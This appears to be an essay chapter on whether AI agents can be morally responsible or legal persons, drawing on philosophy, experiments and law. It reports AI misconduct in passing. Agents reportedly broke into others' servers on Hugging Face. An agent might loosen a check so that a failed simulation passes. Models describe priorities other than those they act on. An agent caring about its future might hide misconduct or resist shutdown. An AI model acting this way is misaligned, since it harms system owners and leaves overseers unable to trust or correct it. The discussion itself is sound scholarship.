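Publicity can change what companies do even without a legal penalty. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions about a year later and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17% for IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, and from 34.5% to 4.1% for the Chinese company Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The software might have improved anyway, but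 the contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the audit helped.

Requiring companies to notify people can also reduce harm. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to tell people about stolen data had reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%. The reduction was modest, but the laws required companies to do little more than send a letter.

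The face-recognition audit gave each company a figure that customers and journalists could compare with its rivals'. The hiring law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500. So far the Super Intelligence Force's notice looks more like the hiring law, because it lets companies decide what counts as an incident and sets no penalty for failing to report one.

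## Could a machine itself be responsible?

The White House task force sent its demands about incidents to companies rather than to their models. That fits two common assumptions, that a machine cannot deserve blame and that the law should not treat it as a person. Someone could accept one and reject the other, because blame and legal status can be separate. Roman slaves could do wrong, but nobody could sue them until they were free. Courts still arrest ships, even though ships cannot do wrong.

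### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to separate morality from minds. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Whether something qualifies depends on which of its features one describes. A passenger would see the learning lift that Matthias imagined adapting to the building, but an engineer reading its code might see only a fixed procedure for updating a table.

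Floridi and Sanders then judge an agent's morality by setting a limit on something observable. Suppose a program learns how much painkiller each patient needs, and the limit is 10 milligrams an hour. The program is morally good if it always respects the limit and evil if it ever exceeds it. It needs no free will, feelings or responsibility to be either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Floridi and Sanders compare such agents to dogs, which people correct or punish without thinking them morally responsible. Engineers can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders call this holding the program "accountable", although the program does not have to explain itself to anybody, as it would under Bovens's definition.

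Calling a machine evil lets people condemn what it did without insisting that a human must be to blame. But a program that exceeded its limit once because of a broken sensor would also count as evil, so the word would mean little more than "outside its specification".

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, accepted that computers matter morally but denied that they are moral agents. On the standard theory of action, an agent's mental states cause a movement that affects someone who can be harmed or helped. Johnson thought computers could meet every condition except having the mental states, above all an intention to act. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John forms the intention to shoot. Johnson traced that intention to John's freedom, which she admitted is somewhat mysterious.

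In Johnson's view, a program has purposes only because a designer built it to behave in certain ways and a user started it. A landmine that kills a child years after a war still does what its designers and the soldiers who buried it prepared it to do, though none of them meant to kill that child. She said the same of a program that learns better ways to break into computers. Its makers are taking a risk if they cannot foresee what it will do.

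Her appeal to freedom will not persuade anyone who thinks people can be responsible in a deterministic world. Her point about designers and users is a good reason to keep examining their conduct, but it does not rule out the machine being responsible too. Parents and teachers shape a child on purpose, and that child may still be responsible as an adult.

### From companies to machines

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, started from companies. He described a company as an AI system that runs on people rather than chips, so anyone who thinks a company can be responsible already accepts one case of artificial responsibility. He applied to machines nearly the same test that he and Pettit set for groups, which requires moral judgement, information and control. He did not think any AI system at the time met these conditions. He also warned against treating a machine as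 responsible merely because no human is, which would be like treating a hurricane as responsible for the damage it causes.

One objection is that a machine, unlike a company, has no members who can understand things on its behalf. List replies that it matters only whether we can challenge a company or a machine with reasons and get a reasoned answer, however it produces that answer. He may be right in principle, but we are confident that a board can understand a complaint because we know what its directors are like. We would need other evidence to be confident that a machine can.

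Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that machines are excused from responsibility because their designers determine the beliefs and desires behind their choices. That describes older software better than language models. For example, Anthropic did not choose to give Claude the "persistence" that the company later complained of.

List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers the first option too demanding because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. For example, a hospital can find out whether a diagnostic program is safe without making it a moral agent.

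### Do AI agents respond to reasons?

List's first condition requires a machine at least to recognise moral considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list the points a good analysis of various dilemmas should make, and compared the results with lists written by philosophers. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with about 70% when they just discussed the dilemma. A much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, covered 81%, so either this kind of moral knowledge is easy to learn from text or the test is easy to pass.

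A model may also recognise a consideration without giving it the right weight. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) examined how eight models revise their views. Each model placed its answer to a dilemma on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for another position. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position up to two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. Differences in argument quality did not explain the gap. Models also gave more weight to a view when the researchers presented it as their own earlier answer. The more capable models resisted a majority but gave way to unanimous opposition.

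People do much the same, and Wang and Koch based their tests on classic experiments in human psychology. It would be hard to exclude machines on these grounds without also excluding many people. Sensitivity to irrelevant emotional details is a stronger objection, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires an agent to respond to reasons in an understandable pattern.

Both studies used written dilemmas, and the evidence from agents carrying out tasks is less encouraging. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got around one obstacle after another, so they were very responsive to reasons that bore on their task, but they apparently gave little or no weight to the fact that the servers belonged to somebody else. Models can still respond to such a reason when somebody states it, as they did to the specific ban on cheating in Köbis's experiments.

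The knowledge condition is easier to meet, at least as List defines it. A model that can explain why false witness statements harm an investigation has the information it needs. It may not have used that information when it filled in the Philadelphia form, but we blame people for similar lapses.

### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models do not respond to reasons at all. In his view, a responsible agent makes commitments, which means taking an act as its own and being able to defend or disown it later. The agent's thoughts must therefore mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is and then picks one, usually with some randomness. Keshet does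 not count this randomness as choice, and he argues that a model that writes out several lines of reasoning and selects the most common conclusion has not endorsed that conclusion.

This description of the mechanism supports a weaker conclusion than Keshet draws. A neuroscientist could describe a judge's brain without mentioning reasons, and the judge might still have them. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict text, without sampling. Developers now also train models by sampling their attempts at tasks and rewarding the successful ones. A model's behaviour therefore depends on more than patterns in human writing, though this does not show that the model understands anything.

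His point about commitment is harder to answer. If a model promises a customer a refund on Monday, the copy that replies on Friday may have no record of it. A developer can add a memory, but thousands of copies may still be making incompatible promises at the same time. It isn't clear whether each copy makes its own promises or the model they share makes all of them, and we can blame only an agent that still exists when the blame is assigned.

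### Explanations and apologies

Being answerable requires giving a reason on request, and that reason should have something to do with the act. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a language model to make choices for 100 invented characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine and gave fixed weights to noise, price and other features. The training showed the model which choices were right but never stated the weights.

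Early in training, the model's choices matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82. But when asked what mattered to the characters, it gave answers that matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but not to describe their choices accurately. So a model can act on one set of priorities and report another, even if nobody has trained it to deceive.

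Atkinson and colleagues could also distinguish models that described their choices accurately from those that did not, without reading their answers. In the accurate models, choosing and describing used more similar parts of the network. If this works outside the laboratory, investigators will be able to check a machine's account of its choices in a way they cannot check a human witness's.

Explanations from ordinary models are also somewhat informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which one model explained its answer to a question, and a second model used that explanation to predict the first model's answer if the question changed. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that did not live up to them. An agent's explanation of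 its own actions is therefore worth considering, but it does not replace a reliable log.

Correcting a model by blaming it is also difficult. Models often concede when a user objects, and Wang and Koch cite research in which models abandoned correct answers, so an apology from a model does not show that it has understood the complaint. The apology may not change later behaviour either, because the next user will meet the same model unless the developer retrains it or gives it a memory. In the conversation McKenna described, the model could respond to blame with a good apology and do the same thing to someone else a minute later.

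### If it cannot feel anything

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that nothing can be responsible unless other people's reactions can affect it, physically or mentally. That is not enough, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The chapter considers it absurd to hold current machines responsible, but uses a thought experiment to leave open whether future machines could be. A scientist replaces your nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do the same job. If you would still feel pain afterwards, a machine could in principle feel it too. A sceptic will deny that you would, and a language model is not a copy of a nervous system anyway.

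How much it matters whether a machine can feel depends on what blame is. On Rosen's view, resentment is never fitting toward something that cannot suffer. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they can act like moral agents but lack sentience. On Graham's narrower account, resentment requires only a failure of respect, though it is doubtful whether something that feels nothing can respect or despise anyone. On Smart's theory of incentives, feeling is irrelevant. A machine also doesn't need to feel anything to give a useful explanation, or for a court to take money from an account in its name.

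*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence if that means being capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Including responsibility in the definition settles too quickly whether a machine can be responsible. Concern for others is a real requirement, though, and so far no test can distinguish real concern from imitation. I think current AI agents meet some of the conditions for answerability, but that there is no good reason yet to consider them blameworthy.

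If machines could feel, that would also change what people owe them. A developer who punished a model that could suffer would need a justification, just as anyone who hurts an animal does.

### Sanctions that arrive too late

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the prospect of punishment would not make machines careful, even setting aside whether they could deserve it. In its example, an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation could get the program to finish by loosening a check that would have exposed an error. A scientist tempted by this shortcut knows that an investigation might damage her career, and this affects her choice. The agent might also predict an investigation, but it has no career to protect, and any consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

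If punishment cannot deter a machine, that is a good reason not to rely on threats, but it does not settle whether the machine deserves blame. A dying man who commits murder is still to blame, even if he will not live long enough to be punished. Consequences also play some part in a model's choices, because developers penalise some conduct during training. DeBardeleben compares this training to moral upbringing, which societies have never relied on without institutions that can investigate and punish.

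Developers could try to build agents that care about their own future. Such an agent would have the same reason to hide its misconduct as the agents Nerantzi and Sartor meant their penalties to deter. DeBardeleben warns that it might also resist being shut down.

Developers already retrain and restrict models after incidents, but these measures are sanctions only if they do more than repair a fault. A sanction is a burden imposed on a wrongdoer because of the wrong, and the wrongdoer should be able to understand it that way. Retraining is not a sanction, just as brain surgery on a violent man would not be. Deleting one copy of a model is even less like a punishment if thousands of identical copies keep running.

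Restricting an agent can resemble punishing it. Suppose an agent can spend up to $500 without approval. After it makes an unwanted purchase, its owner lowers the limit to $50 and records the reason in the agent's memory. If the agent takes this into account in later decisions, the limit affects it much as the risk of losing a licence affects a driver. But the owner would have the same reason to lower the limit if a faulty price list had caused the purchase. The lower limit is a precaution in both cases, and it is also a punishment only if the agent did wrong and has interests that the limit harms.

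### What would legal personhood do?

The law can make something a legal person without answering any of these questions. If an agent that trades in machine parts became a legal person, it could hold a bank account, sign contracts in its own name and take out insurance. A factory damaged by a bad part could sue the agent itself, and a court could take money from its account or order its insurer to pay.

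In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted by List), along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Supporters of electronic personhood could point out that a victim would know whom to sue without having to work out which of several companies was at fault.

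More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the status could not be modelled on a human being, because robots would then have human rights, or on a company, because people direct a company. They also thought the proposal overrated what robots could do. That last objection is less convincing now, and a legislature could create a status that follows neither model. But the Commission never proposed one, and in 2020 Parliament itself recommended that any changes to the law begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

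Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a more durable objection in "Of, for, and by the People" (2017). They accepted that legislatures could make machines legal persons but warned that people would use these machines to escape liability. If the trading agent has €100,000 in its account and €1 million of insurance, and does €3 million of damage, €1.9 million of the damage is left uncovered.

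loss that nobody pays = €3,000,000 − €1,100,000 = €1,900,000

If the law treats the agent as the only wrongdoer, the company that built it and kept its profits owes nothing more. Creditors of the International Tin Council faced a similar problem after it ran out of money in 1985. The Council was an organisation of governments with its own legal personality, and the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not make the member states pay its debts.

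Lawmakers could require more insurance or keep the developer and deployer liable alongside the agent. The second option protects victims fully, as long as those companies can pay. But it removes most of the reason for making the agent a legal person, because victims could have sued the companies anyway.

### Agents without an owner

Personhood would be more useful where there is nobody else to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, a court will have no person to hold responsible. They propose treating personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent might make contracts and pay damages without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

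Leibo and colleagues point to New Zealand, which made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it, but does not describe it as conscious. The researchers think some families may one day feel a similar duty to an AI system that has preserved a grandmother's stories and advice for decades. Such a system might need protection more than liability, so they see no reason to give every AI system the same status.

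This is the best case for personhood because it addresses a practical problem and limits personhood to what would help solve it. But courts must be able to identify the agent and find its assets, and abandoned agents are among the least likely to be registered or insured. Personhood might also encourage people to abandon their agents if doing so ended their liability. A rule that keeps the last known owner liable, like the one in Britain's Animals Act, would deal with many of these cases. For the rest, a legislature could let courts seize the agent's funds without making the software a legal person.

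### Bans in US states

At least three US states have passed laws ruling out personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The laws also cover things other than AI. Utah's includes animals, plants, land, bodies of water and the weather, so its courts and agencies could not give a river the status that the Whanganui has. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and barring them from owning property, managing companies or marrying. A legislature can decide who may own property, but not whether an AI system is sentient.

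A ban on legal personhood for AI makes it harder for a company to present its software as a separate entity with its own debts. It is easiest to pass now, before any business depends on that status. The arguments against a ban are that it changes little today, because no US state treats AI systems as persons, and that it would stop courts from responding if an ownerless agent or a machine that can suffer ever appeared. That restriction on courts is a modest drawback, since a legislature can repeal its own law.

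The bans may also fail to block the easiest route to something like personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, commit it in its founding agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would let a company continue with no human members. If courts allowed it, the company could own property and sign contracts as the program directed, even in a state that denies programs legal personhood.
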